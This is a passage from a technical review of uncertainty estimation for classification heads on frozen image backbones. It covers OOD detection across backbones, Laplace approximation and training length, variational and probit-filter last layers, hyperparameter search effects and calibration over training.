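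The score ranks satellite images by difficulty consistently worse than chance, which supports the explanation. Reversing the ranking would make it better than chance, so the ImageNet features must contain some information about which satellite images are hard, and the head turns it into the wrong ranking. The head is therefore part of the problem, but this doesn't show that ImageNet features contain as much of this information as satellite features do.

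The missing experiment would take little compute. One could run BigEarthNet through the frozen ImageNet backbone, store the features, fit a linear classifier on them and train a new MLP head on the classifier's losses. If this head matched the satellite head, the explanation would be right. If it ended up halfway between the two original heads, the features would account for much of the gap.

### Changing the backbone and keeping the method

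*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) points out that when two heads use the same stored features, any difference between them comes from the heads alone. Keeping the method fixed and swapping the backbone tests the features instead. Müller and Hein's results allow this comparison for OOD detection. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that some of their models missed, averaged over five datasets. All of these models were also trained on ImageNet-1k labels.

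| Backbone | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 81.9 | 67.7 | 45.9 | 43.5 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k first | 81.8 | 44.6 | 30.9 | 27.5 |
| DeiT3-Base | 85.1 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| DeiT3-Base, ImageNet-21k first | 86.7 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 85.5 | 58.8 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base, ImageNet-21k first | 87.6 | 36.5 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
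| CLIP ViT-Large | 88.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 22.4 |
| SigLIP | 89.4 | 45.5 | 28.8 | 24.5 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its features help detect unfamiliar images. ResNet-101 and the ViT-Base are almost equally accurate, but the normalised distance misses 43.5% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-101 and 27.5% with the ViT-Base. SigLIP is the most accurate model in the table but comes third at detection. Janiak and colleagues also found that accuracy gaps of more than ten percentage points did not reliably bring better detection.

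Pretraining data seem to matter more than model size. Pretraining ConvNeXtV2 on ImageNet-21k raised its accuracy by only 2 points but reduced its share of missed images by 16 points. Going from the Base to the Large version of the pretrained model reduced that share only from 21.0% to 18.8%. More labelled data does not always help. Janiak and colleagues found that adding an ImageNet-21k stage cut misses with the plain distance from 45.7% to 35.7% for a ViT but raised them from 37.6% to 40.8% for EVA02.

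Part of the measured benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21k may also be an artefact of the test. One of the five test sets, SSB-hard, consists of ImageNet-21k classes that are absent from ImageNet-1k. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have been trained on labelled examples of those classes, in which case only the final classifier was trained without them.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, removed the classifier altogether. They fitted the label-free Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv3 features, so classification accuracy could not affect the result. They compared it with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features to learn the gradient $s$ of their log-density. Its score is based on

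$$T=\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla s)} .$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s=-\phi$ and $T=\lVert\phi\rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical samples. Real features have a different typical $T$, and ReSCOPED flags images whose $T$ departs from it. The table gives the AUROC, averaged in the ImageNet-200 columns over two sets of unfamiliar images that look much like the ordinary ones.

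| DINOv3 backbone | ImageNet-200, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200, ReSCOPED | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.864 | 0.997 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.970 | 0.983 |

A larger backbone helped much more than a more elaborate detector, and with the largest backbone the two detectors were nearly equal. The larger backbone helped only when the unfamiliar images resembled the ordinary ones. For house numbers, which are easy to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, the score fell slightly as the backbone grew. Barkley and colleagues also report a score of 0.943 for ReSCOPED with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, close to the results of fine-tuned models. Earlier work had argued that fine-tuning was important for such hard cases.

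The quality of uncertainty estimates is harder to separate from accuracy when the task is predicting errors, because changing the backbone also changes which answers are wrong. *SpatialUQ* (2026) applied the same uncertainty score, which measures how consistent a model is across parts of an image, to linear classifiers on two frozen backbones. On 25,596 chest X-rays, the AUROC for detecting failures was 0.825 with CLIP and 0.899 with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. The rank correlation between the uncertainty score and each image's Brier score also rose, from 0.631 to 0.846. The medical features may make uncertainty easier to estimate, or the remaining mistakes may be easier to detect.

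*U-SEG* (2026) shows how strongly accuracy can affect such comparisons. It tested backbones on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and trained them for the task instead of freezing them. Other backbones often matched or beat DINOv2 on uncertainty. On two street-scene datasets, DINOv2 also mostly segmented worse than a ResNet-50, which *U-SEG* gives as a likely reason for DINOv2's weaker failure detection.

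*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* argues that no uncertainty module can correct the poor features of a weak backbone. It also reports that one of its own methods had the best AUROC on all five vision backbones tested. So the best method can stay the same even when the backbone changes how well every method works. In the DINOv3 results, however, the order of two methods did change with the backbone, as Mahalanobis beat ReSCOPED with the smallest one and lost to it with the middle one.

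Poorer features can also lower a head's estimated uncertainty. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* fitted an MLP classifier on frozen ResNet-18 features of CIFAR-10 and measured how far retraining on a test image with a made-up label could pull the classifier towards that label. Under exact Bayesian training, this pull gives the posterior variance of the label's probability. For example, if retraining raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the variance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Using fewer features narrowed the gap between prediction sets made with and without this retraining, which the paper links to a smaller variance. A head with fewer features has fewer uncertain weights, but the discarded features may have been the ones that distinguished an unfamiliar image. Lower average uncertainty is therefore not a reason to prefer one backbone over another.

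## How the head's training budget changes the estimate

Even with the features fixed, the uncertainty estimate depends on the head's training budget: the number of optimisation steps, labelled images, and hyperparameter settings tried. A head can reach its final accuracy long before its uncertainty estimates settle, so accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training.

### Stopping too early or too late

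The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, so its variance depends on where training stopped. The earlier example with one feature and twenty training points shows how much. With a prior precision of 1, the variance at weight $w$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+20\,\sigma(w)\bigl(1-\sigma(w)\bigr)}.$$

The head in the table starts at zero and trains on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay. The last two columns give the probit formula's probability for an ordinary dog, with features (1, 0), and for the toy dog on wheels, with features (1, 3).

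| Weight | Steps | Variance | Ordinary dog | Dog on wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.203 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 2.13 (the MAP estimate) | 95 | 0.345 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 574 | 0.739 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 29,900 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

The least trained head has the smallest variance. Its weight is 1, so it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.73 at each training point. Curvature is largest when the predicted probability is near 0.5, and larger curvature gives a smaller variance. All four heads classify every training point correctly, so their training accuracy does not distinguish them.

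The undertrained head has a small variance, but it isn't overconfident because its logits are small too. The overtrained head is more dangerous because its logit is eight times larger, while its variance is only almost five times larger. It gives the dog on wheels a probability of 0.97.

Overtraining also makes the variance less informative. At a weight of 1, the logit variance for the dog on wheels is 45 times that for the ordinary dog. At a weight of 8, it is 10 times as large, which is the ratio of the squared lengths of the two feature vectors. This is because the posterior now matches the prior, under which the logit variance is $\lVert\phi\rVert^2/\alpha$. If a backbone's feature vectors all have about the same length, this variance is about the same for every image.

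Retuning the prior precision by marginal likelihood at each stopping point removes most of the effect on the dog on wheels, whose probabilities become 0.61, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.59. A more direct remedy is to train the head to convergence with the weight decay that matches the prior. This takes little compute on cached features, and a linear head has only one minimum. Before computing the curvature, one can check that the gradient of the loss, including the weight-decay term, is close to zero.

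### Why the weights keep growing

If some setting of the weights classifies every training image correctly, doubling all the weights doubles every gap between the logits, which lowers the loss on every image. Doubling them again lowers it further, so without weight decay the loss has no minimum, and training keeps making the weights larger.

The growth slows down quickly. In the example, the gradient pushes the weight up at a rate of $1/(1+e^w)$. Treating the steps as continuous, the weight after $n$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ satisfies

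$$w+e^w=1+\eta n,$$

so it grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 4 to 8 takes about fifty times as many steps as reaching 4 did. A training curve can look flat while the curvature is still falling towards zero.

Strong backbones make this situation common. A linear head can fit *any* labels if the training images' feature vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are at least as many features as images. For example, the Flowers-102 dataset has 1,020 training images, and the largest DINOv3 backbone in the experiments below outputs 1,280 features.

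With several classes, the curvature vanishes for the same reason. Images that the head classifies with near certainty add almost nothing to it, so only the prior term $\alpha I$ remains.

If the weights have only become longer, temperature scaling can undo the effect of this growth on the probabilities. In the example, dividing the logits by 1.88 has the same effect as reducing the weight from 4 back to 2.13. But temperature scaling after the Laplace approximation does not restore the lost curvature. That requires dividing the weights themselves by the temperature before computing the curvature. With many features, long training also changes the direction of the weights, which a single temperature cannot correct.

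### Learning the variance during training

Variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL), which Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced in 2024, do not wait until the end of training to compute a covariance. They learn a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$ for each class's weights by gradient descent. In its simplest form, the loss for an image with true class $y$ is

$$-\mu_y^\top\phi+\log\sum_k\exp\!\Bigl(\mu_k^\top\phi+\tfrac12\phi^\top\Sigma_k\phi\Bigr)+\frac1N\,\text{KL}.$$

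The first two terms are an upper bound on the average cross-entropy under the Gaussian. They penalise variance in directions that the training images cover. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the Gaussian is from the prior and keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. Because the loss divides this term by the number of training images $N$, more passes over the data only bring the weights closer to the same optimum.

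*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, by Marković, Heins and colleagues, replaces gradient descent on the head with Bayesian updates, one per batch of images. The method treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. For class $k$, the probability of a yes is $F(w_k^\top\phi)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the same as adding standard normal noise to the score $w_k^\top\phi$ and answering yes if the result is positive.

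If the noisy scores were known, finding the weights would be an ordinary linear regression with an exact Gaussian answer. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the noisy scores from the current weights and labels, and refitting the weights to those scores. Each batch changes the covariance by

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1}=\Sigma_{\text{old}}^{-1}+\sum_n\phi_n\phi_n^\top .$$

This sum has no factor that shrinks as the head becomes confident, so the posterior does not return to the prior when the classes are separable. All classes share the same covariance, so the update takes little compute even when there are many classes.

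### Why repeated passes make the posterior collapse

The updates have the opposite problem when training passes over the same images repeatedly. In the twenty-point example, each pass adds 20 to the precision, so the variance after $m$ passes is $1/(1+20m)$. It is 0.048 after one pass and 0.0005 after a hundred. Under Bayes' rule, each image should count only once, but after a hundred passes the twenty images have counted as two thousand. With more passes, the variance approaches zero and the predictions approach those of a plain head with no uncertainty about its weights.

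Marković and colleagues prevent this with process noise, which means adding a small number $q$ to the variance in every direction before each batch. The batch then reduces the variance again. If a batch adds precision $\lambda$ in some direction, the two effects balance at the variance $v$ that satisfies

$$\frac1v=\frac1{v+q}+\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\approx\sqrt{q/\lambda}\ \text{ for small } q.$$

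With $\lambda=20$ and $q=0.001$, the variance settles at about 0.0066 however long training continues.

The noise also reduces the influence of older batches on the mean. Once the variance has settled, the newest batch has a weight of about $\sqrt{\lambda q}$ in the mean, or 0.14 in this example, so the mean depends mostly on the last seven or so batches. A larger $q$ raises the minimum variance, but the mean then averages over fewer images.

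Marković and colleagues add the noise partly because the best head changes while the backbone trains. With a frozen backbone the best head stays the same, so the noise is better understood as a correction for counting images repeatedly. Its size is chosen by a search on validation data, so the resulting variance is partly tuned.

The floor does not make the estimate independent of the number of steps. In a direction that no training image covers, $\lambda$ is zero, so every batch adds $q$ and nothing removes it. For the wheel feature, a variance that starts at 1 reaches 4 after 3,000 steps and 31 after 30,000. To make a prediction, the method divides all of an image's scores by

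$$s(\phi)=\sqrt{1+q\lVert\phi\rVert^2+\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}.$$

For the dog on wheels, this divisor is 6.1 after 3,000 steps and 16.7 after 30,000. Real features are rarely exactly constant, but directions in which they vary little take a long time to settle.

The divisor acts as a separate temperature for each image. Since it is the same for all classes, it never changes the predicted class.

### The study on frozen DINOv3 features

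Marković and colleagues compared the probit filter with VBLL and an ordinary temperature-scaled linear head. They used four frozen DINOv3 backbones (Small, Base, Large and Huge) and five datasets: Oxford Pets, Food-101, Flowers-102, Stanford Cars and Describable Textures. The training sets had between 1,000 and 75,800 images. All heads used the same cached features and a budget of 30,000 steps, with ten random seeds.

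The same number of steps gave different numbers of passes over the data, because the search chose a different batch size for each head and dataset. For the datasets in the study, 30,000 steps came to between 39 and 10,000 passes.

With the Huge backbone, the filter had the best accuracy and NLL on all five datasets.

| Dataset and score | Linear head with temperature | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
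| Stanford Cars, accuracy | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Stanford Cars, NLL | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
| Oxford Pets, NLL | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |

On Oxford Pets, the filter was also 1.7 percentage points more accurate than both other heads. With this backbone, VBLL did not have a lower NLL than the linear head on any of the five datasets. A learned variance therefore added little to a well-tuned linear head with a temperature.

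The filter's gains in accuracy must come from its average weights, because the divisor can't change the predicted class. Much of the improvement in NLL on Stanford Cars may come from these weights too, since a more accurate head usually has a lower NLL.

The results on smaller backbones were mixed. With the Small backbone, the filter had the lowest NLL on Flowers-102 and Stanford Cars, but the linear head did better on the other three datasets. On Oxford Pets, for example, its NLL was 0.437 and the filter's was 0.464. The linear head also had a lower NLL than the filter on three datasets with the Base backbone and on two with the Large one.

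This trend may have little to do with backbone size, because Marković and colleagues tuned the heads only on Huge and used the same settings for the other backbones. They point out that this limitation applies to all three methods, but it may not affect them equally. The filter's variance floor depends on $q$ and on the scale of the features, which the study did not normalise, so a value of $q$ that suits one backbone can be wrong for another.

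The OOD detection experiments used the Huge backbone with heads trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The score was the highest class probability. The table shows the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, where lower is better.

| Ordinary and unfamiliar images | Linear head with temperature | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
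| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

Better detection did not always come with better probabilities. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the filter had the highest NLL of the three heads, at 0.203 compared with 0.188 for the linear head.

Each run kept only the evaluation with the lowest validation NLL, which amounts to early stopping, so these results do not show how the estimates change during training. With the Huge backbone, the filter needed far less than the full budget on two datasets. Its best evaluation came after a median of 13 of a possible 518 passes on Describable Textures, and 686 of 10,000 on Flowers-102. But 69 of the 598 runs in the comparison of backbones had their best evaluation in the last tenth of the budget, so longer training might have improved their results. Most of these runs used the Small backbone or Food-101.

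### How the hyperparameter search changed the result

In the search behind these runs, Marković and colleagues aimed for 100 completed trials for each combination of head and dataset. The reported runs took about 250 GPU-hours, and the search took substantially more.

Giving every method the same number of trials is reasonable, but it explores some methods' settings less thoroughly than others. VBLL had six settings to tune, while the linear head and the filter each had three, so a hundred trials covered VBLL's search space much more thinly.

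When the search picked the trial with the lowest single validation NLL, it favoured linear heads whose loss fluctuated enough to reach a low value by luck. On Oxford Pets, it selected a learning rate of 0.018 over a setting that was 13 times more stable and had a test NLL 0.032 lower. Averaging the validation NLL over two consecutive evaluations fixed this.

Averaging over five evaluations led the search to choose the smallest process noise allowed, one millionth, and the filter's false-positive rate for CIFAR-10 and SVHN tripled. That would bring the rate to about 2.4%, close to VBLL's 2.6%, so a small change in the search could remove most of the filter's advantage over VBLL on this test.

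The tripling is also the study's most direct evidence that process noise helps detect unfamiliar images, although changing the noise changes the average weights too. The final comparison used a window of two evaluations for every head. Marković and colleagues chose this window after measuring how each window affected the filter's OOD results, so the comparison is not completely independent of that choice.

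Good settings can also be fragile. The setting chosen for the filter on Oxford Pets worked for all ten reported seeds, but about one in nine search trials with the same batch size and number of inner iterations failed with an infinite or undefined loss.

### When OOD detection gets worse during training

Marković and colleagues recorded training curves when they fine-tuned the whole Huge backbone on ImageNet-1k for two epochs, with five seeds per head. Early in training, after 66,000 images, the filter's accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 82.5% for the linear head and 80.0% for VBLL. The filter reached the linear head's final accuracy, NLL and Brier score in 8.7 hours on average, half as long as the linear head's full run. Its final NLL was 0.374, compared with 0.389 for the linear head and 0.403 for VBLL.

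On ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions, every head's AUROC for OOD detection peaked partway through training and then fell. The drop from the peak was 0.059 for the linear head, 0.028 for VBLL and 0.073 for the filter. Accuracy, NLL and Brier score stayed stable or improved over the same period, so someone watching only those three scores would have missed the decline.

The variance floor did not prevent this decline, since the filter lost the most. Marković and colleagues attribute the decline to the closer fit to ImageNet, which also raises the model's confidence on the renditions. Some of that confidence may be justified, because the renditions belong to classes the model knows. A worse AUROC here means that the model separates drawings from photographs less well, not necessarily that it makes more undetected mistakes.

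The experiment does not show whether the same decline would occur with a frozen backbone. Fine-tuning changes the features, which could bring unfamiliar images closer to familiar ones. With frozen features, only the growth and direction of the head's weights could cause the decline.

The fine-tuning runs also show that process noise has to match the length of training. The filter's memory lasts about $1/\sqrt{\lambda q}$ steps. To keep it at the same fraction of a run with $M$ steps, $q$ must be proportional to $1/M^2$, so a run twice as long needs a quarter of the noise. Tests on DINOv3-Large agreed with this rule:

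| Training steps | Best process noise on the grid |
|---|---|
| 781 | 0.000129 |
| 2,502 | 0.0000129 |
| 5,004 | 0.00000129 |

With about a hundred times too much noise, the NLL was lowest near the middle of the run and then rose. A short search that keeps the best point of each curve can miss this rise because it favours settings that do well early. The evidence for the rule is limited because each setting had one seed and the tested values were mostly a factor of ten apart.

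### Whether early models are better calibrated

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, report that calibration is often best fairly early in training. When they trained several image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, ECE reached a minimum and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. For example, when they fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early and a late step, and ECE from 2.8% to 6.3%.

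The paper's method, EUA-Cal, saves the early model and continues training with two extra penalties. One keeps the new predictions close to the early ones, and the other keeps them close to probabilities based on how near an image's early features are to each class's average features. With a ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, EUA-Cal reduced the final ECE from 9.56% to 0.89%, and accuracy stayed at about 87.5%. A later reference model worked less well. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 6.24% with a late reference and 1.28% with an early one.

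Stopping too early can also worsen calibration. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was lowest at epoch 60 and higher at epoch 40. Epoch 60 is also when the training schedule first cut the learning rate, and on Tiny-ImageNet the first cut also came at the chosen epoch, 40. The best stopping point may therefore depend on the schedule as much as on the amount of training. The main comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which might correct much of the late overconfidence with far less computation.

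None of these experiments used a frozen backbone. Xie and colleagues trained or fine-tuned all the weights of their image models, and adapted the language models with small trainable matrices inside the attention layers. They found that as training continues, features form tighter clusters and fewer low-confidence images remain between them. That part of their explanation can't apply to a frozen backbone, because its features don't change. The other part, growing confidence on images the model already gets right, does apply, and the twenty-point example shows it with a single weight.

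Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification*, trained heads on cached features from a frozen backbone. They used 64 features from a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and trained every head for 30 epochs. A linear head had an ECE of 0.036, and a wider softmax head with 14 times as many parameters had an ECE of 0.051, although both were 91.3% accurate. Two heads trained for the same number of epochs can therefore differ quite a lot in calibration.

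Their best head, with an ECE of 0.015, converts the features to complex numbers, scales the resulting vector to length one and rotates it before the final linear layer. Jafari and colleagues attribute the improvement to a limit on the size of the logits. This limit no longer depends on the length of the feature vector, but it still depends on the final layer's weights, which can keep growing. After 30 epochs, this head may simply have smaller logits than the others because it needs larger weights to produce the same confidence. Repeating the comparison after 300 epochs would test this.

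### What an MLP head can learn from the training set

An MLP head that predicts the classifier's loss depends on both its own training budget and the classifier's. The classifier's losses on the training images shrink as it trains. In the twenty-point example, the loss on each point is 0.31 at a weight of 1, 0.11 at 2.13, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. An MLP trained with squared error on the losses at a weight of 8 would learn to output almost zero everywhere.

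A ranking loss is less sensitive to this shrinkage because it uses only the order of the losses. With two classes, scaling up the classifier's weights leaves that order unchanged. But the ranking loss requires the same margin between the head's predictions for losses of 0.0010 and 0.0011 as for losses of 0.1 and 3. When nearly all the losses are tiny, many of the comparisons may reflect noise.

Memorised images are a worse problem, because they can make the MLP rank images incorrectly by uncertainty. Suppose the training set includes twenty photographs so blurred that each could equally well show a husky or a malamute. A linear classifier with 768 features can probably fit all twenty labels, bringing its loss on them close to zero, but it will be wrong on about half of new photographs like these. An MLP trained on the training losses learns to predict a low loss for such photographs.

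Held-out images avoid this problem because the classifier has not fitted their labels. The classifier also makes more mistakes on them. If it is right on 99.9% of 50,000 training images and 90% of 5,000 held-out images, it makes 50 errors on the training set and 500 on the held-out set. A head that learns the probability of an error from the training images would predict 0.1% on average, which is a hundred times too low for new images.

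Five-fold cross-validation gives a held-out loss for every training image, and the final classifier can still train on all of them. The procedure fits a linear classifier on four fifths of the training set, records its losses on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. This takes little compute when the features are cached. The losses will be slightly too high, since each classifier trains on only 80% of the data. The method also can't undo any fitting by the backbone, so it works best when the backbone never trained on these labels.

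This may explain why some MLP heads do well when they learn only from errors on training images. Lafon and colleagues could train their head on CLIP's mistakes on the ImageNet training set because CLIP had not fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labels. Kirchhof and colleagues used losses on the classifier's own training images, but their task had 21,000 classes and their random crops could cover as little as 8% of an image, so the classifier probably still made many mistakes. They did not compare these losses with losses on held-out images.

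Their evidence on the MLP's own training time is also limited. With the stop-gradient, the head kept improving until the end of training. But the classifier was still changing the ViT-Base backbone during that run, so the curve combines the effects of longer head training and new features. Their final head trained for about seven epochs on cached features, with a learning rate that fell almost to zero, and the tests of its design used the same schedule.

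### Fitting the head with fewer examples

The Laplace approximation can use fewer examples to train the weights, to compute the curvature, or both. Reducing the examples for the curvature alone widens the posterior. In the twenty-point example, if the weight stays at 2.13 but the curvature comes from only two of the points, the variance rises from 0.345 to 0.84 and the probability for an ordinary dog falls from 0.88 to 0.86. Multiplying the curvature from the data by ten would correct this, because the two points represent the other eighteen perfectly. Real subsets are less representative and can miss some feature directions completely.

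In *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025) used text rather than images to measure the effect of a smaller sample. They applied a diagonal Laplace approximation to the last layer of E5, a model that turns text into vectors. The test task used data from the MS MARCO collection and involved deciding whether a passage answers a search query.

| Share of the 7,500 fitting examples | ECE |
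|---|---|
| 100% | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.038 |
| 10% | 0.051 |
| 1% | 0.061 |
| No Laplace approximation | 0.063 |

Half the examples gave almost the full benefit. With 10% of the examples, the ECE fell by 0.012, less than half of the 0.027 reduction with the full sample, so the table doesn't support Lim and colleagues' statement that 10% nearly matches the full sample. Using 1%, or about 75 examples, gave almost no benefit.

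A smaller sample should widen the posterior and soften the probabilities more, so it is hard to explain why the ECE moved back towards that of the model without any softening. The model may have gone from overconfident to underconfident, which ECE can't distinguish, or the prior may have differed between samples. Accuracy stayed at about 83.6% throughout, but this is weak evidence that a small sample is harmless, because the usual probit formula can't change the predicted class in a two-class task like this one. With 1,000 classes, a posterior that is much too wide can also lower accuracy.

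When few images have labels, one can train a linear softmax head on those and add unlabelled images from the same source when computing the curvature. This works because the curvature doesn't depend on the labels once the weights are fixed.

An MLP head needs labels to learn when the classifier is wrong. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, 1,000 held-out images contain only about 50 mistakes, which is very few for training an MLP with more than half a million parameters.
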